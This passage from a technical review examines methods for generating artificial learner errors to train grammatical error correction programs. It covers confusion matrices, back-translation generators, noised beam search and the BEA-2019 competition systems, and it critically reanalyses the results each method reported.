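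The middle column matters most for anyone without much corrected text. Three thousand prepositions contain only about 270 errors. Training on them alone gave a poor program, but using them to set the artificial error rates gained about 2 to 3 points, nearly as much as using ten times the data. A program needs millions of examples to learn which contexts call for "on", but far fewer to learn that people confuse "on" with "in". A tenth of the corpus was also enough for articles. Only verb agreement gained noticeably from the whole corpus, because learners make few agreement errors.

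None of these comparisons includes a program trained on random errors at an inflated rate, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from copying the learners' confusions and how much came from letting the program see the writer's original word, which may be wrong. The 2010 results suggest that seeing the writer's word could account for a good part of the gain, at least for articles.

### Errors from speakers of other languages

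Another set of experiments better isolates the value of accurate proportions. The FCE corpus records each writer's first language, so Rozovskaya and colleagues could keep the program, the clean text and the amount of learner data the same and change only which writers' mistakes the statistics came from. They used the probabilistic classifier, so the statistics entered through its priors rather than through artificial errors.

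For Russian, Polish, Spanish and Italian speakers, they compared statistics from the speakers' own language, a closely related language and unrelated languages. They paired Russian with Polish and Spanish with Italian as related languages. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Error kind | No learner statistics | Unrelated languages | Related language | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 30.7 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
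| Prepositions | 22.4 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| Verb agreement | 34.7 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 38.8 |

Statistics from unrelated languages gave between a third and a half of the gain that the writers' own language gave. A related language gave most or all of it. These results are clearer evidence than the 2010 experiments that proportions matter, and they are also evidence that inaccurate proportions are better than none. The best statistics beat the unrelated ones by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, but the researchers report that these differences are statistically significant.

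Across eleven first languages, the researchers also compared each group's own statistics with a mixture from the other ten. The mixture gave between 60% and 80% of the gain, depending on the kind of error. A group's own statistics could also be worse than the mixture. The preposition score for Korean speakers fell from 22.8 with the mixture to 20.7 with their own statistics, while the score for French speakers rose from 21.0 to 23.4.

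The amount of data seems to explain much of this for prepositions. The four groups with the most preposition errors all did better with their own statistics, but only the Italian speakers did among the seven groups with fewer. The researchers kept the sample sizes equal, so a small sample from a group's own speakers can be a worse guide than a more varied sample of the same size.

They recommend having more than 200 preposition errors before relying on one group's statistics. They assume that one word in ten is a preposition and one preposition in ten is wrong, so this requires about 20,000 words of corrected writing. (They give 2,000, which looks like a slip.) For verb agreement, they thought about 40 errors would be enough, because there are fewer possible confusions.

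They also tried to predict who would benefit. For each confusion i, let t be its percentage share of a group's errors and o its share among speakers of the other languages. The distance between the two groups is then

√( Σ (tᵢ − oᵢ)² × tᵢ )

The extra factor tᵢ gives more weight to the group's most frequent confusions. Greek speakers, whose own language has articles, add an unnecessary "the" more often than the others do and leave out a needed one less often. Their distance for article errors was 83.6, and using their own statistics instead of the mixture improved F1 by 5.3%. For Russian speakers, the distance was 43.4 and the improvement was 1.4%. Verb agreement showed a similar pattern, with a distance of 127.0 and an improvement of 15.4% for Japanese speakers, compared with 49.1 and 1.0% for Thai speakers.

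The theory about proportions predicts this pattern, but the pattern rests on four cases, and the researchers picked each pair because the two groups had responded differently. The measure would need to be tested on the remaining languages before anyone used it to decide whose errors to collect.

### Errors from Wikipedia and errors in context

Researchers can sometimes find natural errors without asking anyone to correct learners' writing. In 2013, Aoife Cahill and colleagues used Wikipedia's revision history, which keeps every version of an article. When an editor changes only a preposition, the old and new versions form a training pair. The team collected more than a million such corrections and reported that programs trained on them handled three quite different sets of test texts better than programs trained in the usual ways. However, these errors come from Wikipedia's writers, many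 of whom are native speakers rather than learners.

Cahill and colleagues also trained programs on artificial preposition errors. Programs trained on either natural or artificial errors usually beat programs trained on clean text. Rozovskaya and colleagues objected that the clean-trained programs had no tuned threshold. Without one, such programs change far too many words, so their precision is very low. The advantage of artificial errors may therefore come partly from a weak baseline. The objection does not apply to the 2010 and 2017 experiments, where the clean-trained programs did have a threshold.

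All the generators based on confusion matrices ignore context. In 2014, Mariano Felice and Zheng Yuan tried to improve the placement of errors by making their probabilities depend on linguistic information about the surrounding words. For articles, they used the part of speech of the main noun; for verb agreement, the form of the verb itself; and for prepositions, the broad meaning of the noun, such as whether it names a place or a time. They trained a translation-style program on the resulting text.

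They found that different kinds of information suited different kinds of error, and that artificial errors raised precision and lowered recall. Rozovskaya and colleagues noted that the paper reports no improvement over training on a corpus of natural errors. This is the only experiment in the group aimed at the placement of errors, where realism should, in theory, matter most, and its results are mixed. This may be because counting errors separately for each context leaves very few examples of each, the same shortage that made small first-language samples unreliable.

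Felice and Yuan covered five kinds of error, more than the other experiments on correction. Those five make up 35.7% of the errors in the training data for the CoNLL-2014 competition, so their generator produced no examples of the remaining 64%.

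## Experiments with error generators learned from data

Researchers can train a generator on learners' sentences and their corrections, so that it learns to make whatever errors the learners made. They don't need to choose which kinds of error to imitate, as Felice and Yuan did when they picked five. Researchers call this method back-translation because it came from machine translation, where Rico Sennrich and colleagues proposed it as a way to make extra training data. According to a survey by Bryant and colleagues, it was first used for error detection in 2017 and for error correction in 2018. *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) applies it to Arabic, using tags to specify which errors the generator should make.

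### How a model learns to make errors

An error generator is trained on the same sentence pairs as a GEC program. A pair might contain a learner's sentence, "We went shop on Saturday", and its correction, "We went shopping on Saturday". A GEC program takes the learner's sentence as input and learns to produce the correction. To build a generator, researchers swap the two, so the model takes the correction as input and learns to produce the learner's sentence. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the GEC program learns p(c | s) and the generator learns p(s | c), which is the error process.

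A confusion matrix describes the same process one word at a time, while the reversed model takes the whole sentence as input. The model can therefore learn that a confusion is common in one context and rare in another. In principle, it can imitate the kinds, proportions, rate and placement of errors all at once.

The researchers then feed the trained generator correct text, such as "At the moment I'm in Spain," an example from *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018). The generator writes a new version of the sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the original sentence and the words it has written so far. Usually the most likely choice is to copy the next word of the original. Here it wrote "During" instead of "At" and copied the rest, which gave "During the moment I'm in Spain."

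A separate program lines up the two versions and marks as incorrect any word that doesn't match its counterpart. It also marks the word after a gap, because a reader would notice something missing there. In this sentence it marks only "During". The marked sentence is a training example for an error detector. To train a correction program, researchers would use the damaged sentence as the input and the original as the answer.

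The last step is to filter the output. Kasewa and colleagues discarded duplicates and any sentence with more than five errors. In 2019, Zheng Yuan and colleagues added a check with a language model, which estimates how probable a sentence is as English. The damaged version should be less probable than the original. If it isn't, the generator may have written a correct sentence, and a program trained on that pair would learn to change correct English.

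### Statistical translation and extracted patterns

Rei, Felice and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns*, compared two ways of learning errors from the FCE training set. Felice and Yuan's five kinds of error left out most of the mistakes learners make, so Rei and colleagues designed both methods to cover every kind.

One generator was a reversed translation system of the older statistical type, which learned a table pairing short phrases with what learners write instead. A language model trained on the learners' uncorrected sentences helped it choose between possible outputs.

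The other method extended Felice and Yuan's. It stored each correction as a pattern with up to one word of context on either side. From the Saturday sentence, it would learn that "shopping" can become "shop" between a past-tense verb and a preposition. The researchers kept the 35,625 patterns that occurred at least five times. For each clean sentence, the program used the frequencies in the learner corpus to set the number of errors, then drew at random from the patterns that fitted.

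Rei and colleagues show what each system did to a sentence that begins "We are a well-mixed class with equal numbers of boys and girls". Felice and Yuan's generator changed "We are" to "We am". The patterns produced "boys an girls" and, later in the sentence, "20 year old". The translation system wrote "equals numbers".

The team added the artificial sentences to the FCE training set and trained a neural network to detect errors. The table shows F0.5 on the FCE test set and on the CoNLL-2014 essays, which have two sets of annotations.

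| Training data | FCE | CoNLL-2014, first annotation | CoNLL-2014, second annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner text only | 44.8 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| Plus five kinds of error | 46.5 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| Plus patterns for all kinds | 47.8 | 19.5 | 28.5 |
| Plus translation | 48.4 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Plus patterns and translation | 49.1 | 21.9 | 30.1 |

The second and third rows are nearly a controlled test of coverage, because the pattern method works much like Felice and Yuan's but covers every kind of error. Covering the extra kinds added 0.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers report that every type of artificial data significantly improved on learner text alone, and that the combination significantly beat the five-kind generator. They don't report a significance test for the smaller gain from covering all kinds of error instead of five.

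With the missing kinds of error covered, precision on FCE rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, but recall fell slightly, from 25.6% to 24.7%. This suggests that missing kinds of error had not been the problem, probably because every detector also trained on the real FCE sentences, which already contained the full range of errors. Of the individual methods, only the translation system raised recall above that of learner text alone on all three tests.

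The combination may also have benefited from having more data. Each method supplied three damaged versions of the text, so the combined training set probably held twice as much artificial data as either method produced alone. In another experiment, the same team found that adding more versions from the translation system improved the detector.

### A neural generator and a test on a human judge

Kasewa and colleagues replaced the statistical system with a small neural network, trained on the FCE corpus alone. They used it to add errors to the corrected FCE sentences, the example sentences of a vocabulary list called the English Vocabulary Profile, and 8.4 million tokens of Simple Wikipedia. With artificial data from all three, the detector's F0.5 on FCE rose from 48.2 to 55.6. On the two CoNLL annotations it rose from 17.4 to 28.3 and from 25.5 to 35.5.

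Even without artificial data, their detector scored higher than the one in the earlier experiment, which scored 44.8, so comparing gains is fairer. Both teams added errors to FCE and the vocabulary list. Artificial data from these two sources added 6.4 points with the neural generator and 4.3 with the patterns and statistical translation combined.

Rei and colleagues had found that damaging text close in style to the test essays helped more than simply adding more text. The Wikipedia results complicate that finding, because errors learned from exam scripts improved detection in the CoNLL essays more when the researchers inserted them into Wikipedia text than when they inserted them into the exam scripts. The scores also kept rising as the researchers added more Wikipedia text.

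The team also tested three ways of choosing each word. The simplest always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws a word at random after adjusting the probabilities. If p is a word's probability and τ is the temperature, its new probability is proportional to

p^(1/τ)

The researchers set τ to 0.05, which raises each probability to the 20th power. A word that was twice as probable as its rival becomes about a million times as probable, so the method picks a word other than the most probable one only when the two are nearly equal in probability. Beam search, the third method, keeps a list of the most probable partial sentences and extends all of them before choosing. With 11 candidates, it took about 11 times as long as the simplest method. Detectors trained on its output performed best in a comparison that used sentences from the vocabulary list.

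To find out whether the errors looked human, Kasewa and colleagues mixed 50 artificial sentences with 50 faulty sentences by real learners and asked one person to pick out the artificial ones. They did this for each method. The judge reached an F1 of at most 39.39, from which they concluded that most of the sentences pass for human. But F1 is a poor measure here, because a judge who called every sentence artificial would score 66.7. This judge had to be confident before marking a sentence, and marked few. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

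| Way of choosing words | F1 | Sentences marked artificial | Of these, really artificial | Correct judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 39.4 | 16 | 13 | 60 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.9 | 22 | 14 | 56 |
| Beam search | 22.2 | 14 | 7 | 50 |

The judge could spot some output from the simplest method but did no better than chance on output from beam search. In this experiment, the variant whose output looked most human also trained the best detector. The evidence is weak because there was only one judge, and temperature sampling and beam search differed by only six judgments.

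The paper describes taking ten damaged versions of each sentence from every method, but always choosing the most probable word normally gives the same sentence every time. After the researchers removed duplicates, beam search may have had more examples, and more varied ones, which could also confound the comparison.

The human-looking sentences did not match the learners' mix of errors. The researchers classified samples of the artificial errors by hand. Among errors they could assign to a part of speech, nouns accounted for 43% with beam search and 13% in FCE, while verbs accounted for 16% and 34%. Spelling mistakes made up 4% of all errors with beam search and 11% in FCE. Over all parts of speech, the other two methods were only slightly closer to the learners than beam search was.

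### Why the likeliest version has too few errors

A generator can learn the error process perfectly and still produce too few errors. Suppose a learner gets each word of a ten-word sentence wrong 10% of the time, independently. The whole sentence is correct with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and contains an error the other 65% of the time. But that 65% is divided among many incorrect versions. If a particular wrong word appears in its position 5% of the time, the version with only that error has a probability of about 2%. The correct sentence is 18 times as probable, so a search for the most probable output returns the sentence unchanged.

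Xie, Genthial and colleagues (2018), in *Noising and Denoising Natural Language*, call this the one-to-many problem. They found that sentences from plain back-translation differed from their originals much less than learners' sentences differ from their corrections. The few errors that appear will also be repetitive, because only the most common confusions can be more probable than a correct word. Taking ten candidates per sentence, as Kasewa and colleagues did, probably eases the problem, since the lower-ranked candidates have to differ from the first.

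A more recent language model showed the same shortfall. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned the model on learners' essays with tagged errors, then had it write new essays. These generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real ones, although the mix of error types was broadly similar. With larger training sets, grading programs trained on these essays still beat programs trained on essays from a generator fine-tuned without error tags in 11 of 12 comparisons.

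### Adding noise to the search

Xie and colleagues pushed the generator away from its most likely output by lowering candidates' scores at each step of beam search, in one of three ways. A rank penalty lowers a candidate's score in proportion to its rank among the continuations of the same partial sentence. A top penalty lowers only the best candidate's score. Random noising lowers every candidate's score by r × β, where r is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each candidate and β is a constant.

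Suppose β is 8, and the generator gives "at" a probability of 90% and "during" a probability of 1%. Scores are log probabilities, so "during" scores 4.5 (ln 90) lower. It outranks "at" if the penalty on "at" is at least 4.5 larger than the penalty on "during", which happens about 10% of the time. A word with a probability of 0.01% scores 9.1 lower than "at", and no penalty of 8 or less can make up that difference. Within a single step, random noising can therefore promote plausible alternatives but not absurd ones.

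The researchers started with 1.3 million real sentence pairs, mostly from Lang-8, and added about a million damaged sentences from the *New York Times*. For comparison, they tried adding undamaged sentences, sentences with random deletions and swaps of letters and words, or 2 million more real pairs from Lang-8. They tested on the CoNLL-2014 essays and on JFLEG, a set of learners' sentences that people rewrote to sound fluent. The JFLEG score, GLEU, measures overlap with those rewrites.

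The researchers also tested whether they themselves could tell generated errors from real ones. They saw a correct sentence and two faulty versions of it, one written by a learner and one by a generator, and had to say which was artificial. If the two were indistinguishable, they would be wrong 50% of the time. One artificial sentence was "But at the first time, I suffer from a horrible pain on my jaw".

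| Added to the real data | Evaluators wrong (%) | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | JFLEG (GLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 52.7 | 27.5 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| Undamaged sentences | – | 52.3 | 27.5 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| Random deletions and swaps | 14.8 | 51.4 | 30.3 | 45.1 | 55.9 |
| Plain back-translation | 33.0 | 54.7 | 29.6 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Rank penalty | 33.6 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Top penalty | 48.0 | 50.9 | 34.7 | 46.6 | 55.5 |
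| Random noising | 42.8 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 56.6 |
| 2 million more real pairs | – | 57.2 | 32.0 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

Random noising raised F0.5 by 4.5 points, about twice as much as plain back-translation did, and nearly all of the gain was in recall. Recall rose for all ten most frequent error types. A million artificial pairs did almost as well as 2 million more real pairs from Lang-8. Lang-8 is a weak comparison, however, because its members left many errors uncorrected. The researchers acknowledge that the news prose used to make the artificial pairs may resemble the test essays more than forum posts do.

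Random deletions and swaps, one of the two simplest generators, matched the learners' error rate, but the errors were unrealistic. Plain back-translation, the other, made much more convincing errors but too few. On the CoNLL essays, plain back-translation scored 1.7 points higher. On JFLEG, random errors scored 2.1 points higher, even though evaluators recognised them as artificial most easily. Xie and colleagues suspect that random errors did better there because many of the errors in JFLEG are misspellings.

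Another way to get more errors is to draw each word at random according to the generator's probabilities instead of using beam search. This should reproduce the learners' error rate if the generator has learned it well, although it will sometimes produce a very improbable sentence. Bryant and colleagues report that in 2021 Stahlberg and Kumar got better results this way than with beam search.

### Comparing and combining generators

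In *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction*, Htut and Tetreault (2019) studied how much the design of the generator matters. They trained four kinds of neural network, both as generators and as GEC programs, on 1.14 million real sentence pairs from NUCLE and the Cambridge Learner Corpus. They then mixed increasing amounts of artificial sentences into the real data.

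Two of the designs made useful generators: the Transformer, which is the design behind today's large language models, and a convolutional network (CNN), which works with short stretches of neighbouring words. With errors from the CNN, the Transformer's F0.5 on the CoNLL-2014 essays rose from 36.3 to 45.5 at a million artificial sentences, then dropped to 42.0 at two million. The other two designs, which try to learn sentence structure, did badly with so much artificial data. One fell from 43.6 to 31.7 and the other from 36.6 to 20.1.

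When the researchers cut the real data to NUCLE's roughly 52,000 pairs, adding a million artificial sentences improved three of the four programs, and the Transformer's score rose from 11.2 to 22.8. This fits the theoretical result that less relevant data helps when real data is scarce and can hurt when it is plentiful. But the generators had learned from the full 1.14 million pairs, so someone with only NUCLE should not expect the same gain. Programs trained on artificial errors alone scored 12.8 at best.

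Htut and Tetreault read the artificial sentences and found many errors that no person would make, such as "not much downward" for "not much better". They conclude that unrealistic errors can do serious damage, but some of their results make this hard to judge. Adding 10,000 sentences from a rule-based generator, less than 1% of the training data, cut the four programs' scores from 35–44 to 3–14. So few sentences seem unlikely to do that, however poor they were. The Transformer also fell to 20.1 with 10,000 sentences from its own generator, then recovered to 43.9 with 50,000. Both results look more like unstable training than the effect of bad errors.

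Koyama, Hotate and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Grammatical Error Correction Using Back-Translation Models*, ran a steadier comparison, averaging every result over three runs. They pre-trained each GEC program, a Transformer, on 9 million artificial pairs, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on about 565,000 real pairs. The error generators were a Transformer, a CNN and an LSTM (an older design that reads one word after another), and all three used random noising. The table shows F0.5 on the BEA-2019 test set.

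| Generator | Edits in artificial data (millions) | Different edits (millions) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 50.2 |
| Transformer | 64.7 | 12.4 | 32.7 | 58.4 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 17.7 | 31.4 | 59.3 |
| LSTM | 90.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 58.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the LSTM's errors were clearly the worst training data. Afterwards, the 7.5-point gap between the LSTM and the Transformer disappeared. This agrees with the prediction that real learner text makes up for unrealistic artificial errors. It also means that a generator's quality may hardly affect the final score of a program with plenty of real data.

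The generators also made far too many errors, averaging between 7 and 10 edits per sentence. Even if the Wikipedia sentences were 30 words long, that would be at least 24 edits per 100 words, more than twice the learners' rate in the BEA-2019 corpus. The programs still gained 8 or 9 points, which supports the view that a wrong error rate is easy to repair.

The Transformer also made too few punctuation errors, which were about 6% of its edits but 17.2% of those in the BEA-2019 training set. Punctuation improved least of all the error types. The programs scored 64.6 to 67.8 on it, against 65.6 with no artificial data, while their scores on determiners rose by about 11 points. The shortage of punctuation errors may have held the programs back, but the results for other types give little support for that explanation. Koyama and colleagues expected the generator that made the most errors of a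 type to produce the best program for that type. This happened for 6 of 14 types, and with three generators, chance alone would give 4 or 5.

They then pre-trained on 18 million pairs, half from the Transformer and half from the CNN, which gave 60.2. The same number of pairs from two Transformers that differed only in their random starting point also gave 60.2, and two CNNs gave 59.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a second damaged version of each sentence, whatever its source. The mixture of designs had its clearest advantage on errors that fit none of ERRANT's named types, where it scored 34.2, against 31.8 for two Transformers and 31.6 for two CNNs.

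### Errors from translated fragments

All these generators need corrected learner text to learn from. Sjöblom, Creutz and Vahtola (2021), in *Grammatical Error Generation Based on Translated Fragments*, used ordinary translation programs instead. Learners often carry over the grammar and vocabulary of their first language, and the researchers tried to imitate this by translating without context. They took film subtitles and European Parliament proceedings in 13 languages, cut each sentence into fragments of about three words, translated each fragment separately into English and joined the results.

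In translation, a Russian sentence meaning "I never stopped thinking about you" became "And never I stopped to think about You". In a French sentence about a story that is just beginning, *histoire* became "history" instead of "story". But many outputs were too garbled to pass for a learner's writing. The researchers compared the edits in each sentence with those in real learner text and threw out 60% of the sentences, mostly longer ones. The method needs some corrected learner text for this filter, though not for the translation programs.

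They compared the result with data from the 2019 competition's winning team, which relied on random edits and confusions between similarly spelled words. Both GEC programs then trained on the same real learner text. With 4.6 billion words of artificial data each, the fragment program scored 65.4 on the BEA-2019 test set and the other scored 66.4. On 320 sentences from Finnish language exams, which contain more errors, the fragment program scored 53.4 against 52.6. When both programs used about 650 million words made from the same sentences, they scored nearly the same on BEA-2019 (59.9 against 60.1), and the fragment program scored 3 points higher on the Finnish exams. The researchers used the exam sentences to study how the two programs behaved, not as a blind test.

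The two programs behaved much alike, although they learned from very different errors. They gave identical output for 65% of the BEA-2019 development sentences and 57% of the exam sentences. The fragment program corrected misspellings at least as well as the other program. It presumably learned to do so from the real learner text, since translation programs hardly ever misspell a word. The fragment program could also tell "prize" from "price", a confusion that appeared in almost 4,000 of its artificial sentences. But it failed to correct "selling" to "for sale" in the one exam sentence with that mistake, even though it had seen 800 examples.

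### Looking human and training well

Two of these experiments measured both how human the errors looked and how well they trained a program. In Kasewa and colleagues' experiment, beam search did best on both measures. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the top-penalty method fooled evaluators most often, but random noising trained a better program, by 2.4 points on the CoNLL essays. With 100 sentences per method and two evaluators for each, the difference in how often the two methods fooled people could be due to chance. On JFLEG, the random swaps that evaluators recognised most easily trained a better program than plain back-translation did, which is stronger evidence that more human-looking errors don't always train a better program.

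The connection is loose partly because human evaluators judge sentences one at a time. The theory concerns the distance between whole collections of real and artificial text, and a classifier trained to separate them can detect differences in frequency that no single sentence reveals. A generator that only ever turned "information" into "informations" would fool every evaluator, because learners do make that error, but a program trained on its output would learn to correct only that word.

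The experiments also changed several things at once. Random noising made errors more convincing than plain back-translation did, but it also made them more numerous and more varied. Neither team isolated the value of human-looking errors, which would require varying how natural the errors look while keeping their number and kinds fixed.

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate students' mistakes in programming exercises, and measured realism and variety separately. They concluded from a blind test on 401 pieces of code that experts could not tell the imitations from real mistakes. They also measured how far each artificial mistake was from the most similar real one, and how much the artificial mistakes differed from one another. A generator that only repeated the students' most common mistake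 would score perfectly for closeness but zero for variety. When one model revised its mistakes in response to criticism, they came closer to real ones than under its other two prompts, but the average difference among the artificial mistakes fell from about 63 to 47.

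## Competition systems and pre-training on crude noise

The winners of the BEA-2019 competition used an ordinary spellchecker to make 100 million sentences with artificial errors. They took little from learners' writing except a rough error rate. Their result is the best argument that the volume of artificial data matters more than its realism. It came at the end of a period of rapid progress. According to *Grammatical Error Correction in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2019), scores on the CoNLL-2014 test set had risen by more than 60% since the 2014 competition.

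The BEA-2019 organisers ran three tracks. In the restricted track, teams could use the four public learner corpora, about 1.2 million sentences, and as much uncorrected text as they liked. In the low-resource track, the only corrected learner text was the BEA-2019 development set of 4,384 sentences, though teams could add automatically extracted data, such as edits from Wikipedia. The third track had no such limits. The same two teams came first and second in both limited tracks, and they generated their artificial errors in very different ways.

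### Errors from a spellchecker

The winning team, from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft, described its system in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Unsupervised Pre-training on Synthetic Data* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Heafield, 2019). The team ran a spellchecker on every word in its vocabulary, including correctly spelled ones, and kept up to 20 suggestions for each. The spellchecker ranks suggestions by how similar they are to the word in spelling and sound. Its suggestions for "student" included "students", "strident" and "stunt".

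To damage a sentence, the program first draws an error rate from a bell curve with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 20%. It multiplies this rate by the length of the sentence, rounds the result and picks that many words at random. (A little under a quarter of such draws fall below zero, so many sentences presumably get no errors at this stage.) It then does one of four things to each chosen word:

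- with probability 0.7, it replaces the word with one of the spellchecker's suggestions
- with probability 0.1, it deletes the word
- with probability 0.1, it inserts a random word after it
- with probability 0.1, it swaps the word with the next one

Finally, it damages the letters of 10% of the words in the same four ways, which adds misspellings.

In the team's example, "But they have left their exam rooms and come out the streets" became "But they have lift their exm rooms end out the streets". Later, "hands" became "lands" and "monks" became "monos". The supposedly clean original already contained an error, "to joining hands".

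The method uses no information about context or about which mistakes learners make. It still produces some of their errors by accident, because different forms of a word tend to be spelled alike. For example, the suggestions for "issued" include "issue" and "issues". But the suggestions for "is" are "IRS", "ISO", "OS", "US", "us", "Si" and "its". They don't include "are" or "was", so the generator would hardly ever produce one of the most common agreement errors.

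The table gives F0.5 for a single network before the team added its other improvements.

| Training data | BEA-2019 development set | FCE test set |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| Artificial data only | 26.8 | 34.0 |
| Artificial data, then real data | 48.9 | 52.7 |

A program trained on the artificial data alone found only 10.6% of the errors in the development set. But pre-training on the artificial data before training on real data raised the score by 6.5 points on one test and 5.2 on the other.

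Practice at changing "lands" back to "hands" seems to help a program correct learners' English because it trains the program on the whole task, which is to read a faulty sentence and copy it with a few changes. Learning what correct English looks like, which is the p(c) in Bayes' rule, seems to explain little of the benefit. The team tested something close to this by pre-training only the half of the network that writes the output, as a language model, and the score rose only from 42.4 to 42.7. Pre-training the whole network on damaged sentences helped far more. Most of a corrected sentence is copied: *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training* (Choe, Ham and colleagues, 2019), by the team that came second, reports that 83% to 97% of the words in corrected text are exact copies of the learner's, depending on the corpus.

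Some kinds of crude noise work better than others. In early tests, the Edinburgh team found that the spellchecker's suggestions worked better than words chosen by the number of differing letters or by similarity of meaning.

### Learners' edits in reverse

The second team, from the South Korean internet company Kakao, ran ERRANT on corrected learner text, collected the edits that occurred at least four times, and built a dictionary of what learners write in place of each word. The entry for the word "for" might contain "during", "in", "four" and "for" itself, since learners often get it right.

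When a word in clean text is in the dictionary, the generator has a 0.9 probability of replacing it with one of the word's entries, chosen in proportion to how often learners wrote each one. The entry chosen is often the word itself, so fewer than 90% of these words become errors. In effect, the dictionary is a confusion matrix for every common word.

A second rule, applied to the remaining words, replaces prepositions with other prepositions, switches nouns between singular and plural, and changes verbs to other forms. White and Rozovskaya give its probability as 0.15 per word, although they used 0.10 in their reconstruction of the method.

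The Kakao team applied the two rules to novels, dictionary example sentences and Wikipedia articles. It made several corrupted copies of the smaller collections to balance the sources, and ended with 45 million sentence pairs. The two teams' official results were close in one track and far apart in the other.

| Team | Restricted track | Low-resource track | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh and Microsoft | 69.47 | 64.24 | 5.23 |
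| Kakao | 69.00 | 58.80 | 10.20 |

The third-placed team in the low-resource track scored 51.81, well behind the top two. But Kakao's score fell about twice as much as the other leading team's. This looks odd, because Kakao's method was built on learners' errors, and realistic errors ought to help most when real data is scarce.

The comparison is not a fair test of the two kinds of noise, because the teams also used different real data in the low-resource track. The Edinburgh team took 56 million edited sentences from Wikipedia and fine-tuned on the 2 million most similar to the learner text. Kakao continued training on only about 3,000 learner sentences. Kakao's paper also reports 61.47 for its low-resource system, not 58.80, which would make the fall 7.6 points.

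Kakao's artificial errors got only slightly worse when the dictionary used to make them came from fewer sentences. With a dictionary drawn from the 34,000 sentences of the BEA-2019 training set, the program scored 54.82 on the test set before training on any real sentences. With one drawn from 3,000, it scored 51.71. Rozovskaya and colleagues had found the same with prepositions.

### How much real data crude noise needs

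For a comparison that the competition could not provide, Kakao also pre-trained a second program on random errors. It made these by inserting, deleting or replacing words, with a probability of 0.1 for each operation, and sometimes by reordering them. Both programs then went through the same later stages. In the restricted track, these were training on all four learner corpora and then fine-tuning on the BEA-2019 corpus alone. The table shows F0.5 scores on the BEA-2019 test set.

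| Stage | Learners' edits | Random errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted track: pre-training only | 54.82 | 32.25 | 22.57 |
| plus all learner corpora | 62.28 | 57.00 | 5.28 |
| plus fine-tuning on BEA-2019 | 63.05 | 60.22 | 2.83 |
| Low-resource track: pre-training only | 51.71 | 32.01 | 19.70 |
| plus 3,000 learner sentences | 55.98 | 35.44 | 20.54 |

Kakao first ran a spellchecker over the text, and the spellchecker alone scored 32.69. So the program pre-trained on random errors had learned to correct almost nothing by itself. After training on the learner corpora, the program scored 57.00, and the earlier gap nearly disappeared. With 3,000 learner sentences, the gap stayed at about 20 points.

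This is what the theory predicts about scarce data. It also limits the case for volume, because pre-training on 45 million pairs of crude noise was nearly as good as pre-training on realistic errors for a team with a million corrected sentences, but nearly useless for a team with 3,000. Choe and colleagues concluded that pre-training on realistic errors substitutes for training on real ones. The restricted results are consistent with this. The dictionary came from the BEA-2019 training set, so the first program had already been trained on the kinds of errors learners make in that corpus, and the last stage of fine-tuning added 0.8 points to its score. The second program was trained on those errors later and gained 3.2 points.

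The two teams' development scores show the same reversal. Before training on any real data, Kakao's program scored 40.82 and Edinburgh's 26.76. After training on all of it, a single Kakao network scored 47.75 and a single Edinburgh network 48.92. Part of the early gap arose because the teams used different networks and clean text, and because Kakao's figures include its spellchecker. But Edinburgh finished ahead with less realistic errors and more than twice as many of them.

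### Random noise against back-translation

*An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction* (Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the effect of the amount of artificial data, which the competition entries did not. It also varied the kind of error and how the data was used. The experiments used about 561,000 real sentence pairs and an unmodified Transformer, and each of these results is an average over five runs.

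Their random noise was cruder than Edinburgh's and did not resemble learners' errors. For each word or fragment of a word, the program replaced it with a blank with probability 0.5, deleted it with probability 0.15, inserted a random one with probability 0.15, and left it unchanged with probability 0.2. In "He threw the sandwich at his wife", it blanked out "at" and "wife", inserted a stray "o" and removed the middle of "sandwich".

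The alternative was back-translation with the random noising that Xie and colleagues had found best. When Kiyono and colleagues mixed about 1.4 million artificial pairs into the real data, random noise won:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 46.6 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Plus back-translation | 42.5 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
| Plus random noise | 48.9 | 25.7 | 41.4 |

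This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, whose back-translated errors beat random ones on the CoNLL essays, but Kiyono and colleagues' two programs differed in how they balanced precision and recall. Back-translation trained the program to change more, which raised recall but lowered precision, and F0.5 gives precision more weight. If the two count equally, back-translation leads by about 36 to 34. Kiyono and colleagues don't describe tuning a threshold for either program, and by the odds argument a higher threshold might have restored some of the back-translation program's precision.

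The order changed again when they pre-trained on the artificial pairs and fine-tuned on the real ones. With 1.4 million pairs, random noise scored 38.5, slightly below the program that used no artificial data, and back-translation scored 41.1. With 14 million pairs, random noise scored 42.0 and back-translation 44.5. Back-translation was about 2.5 points ahead at both sizes.

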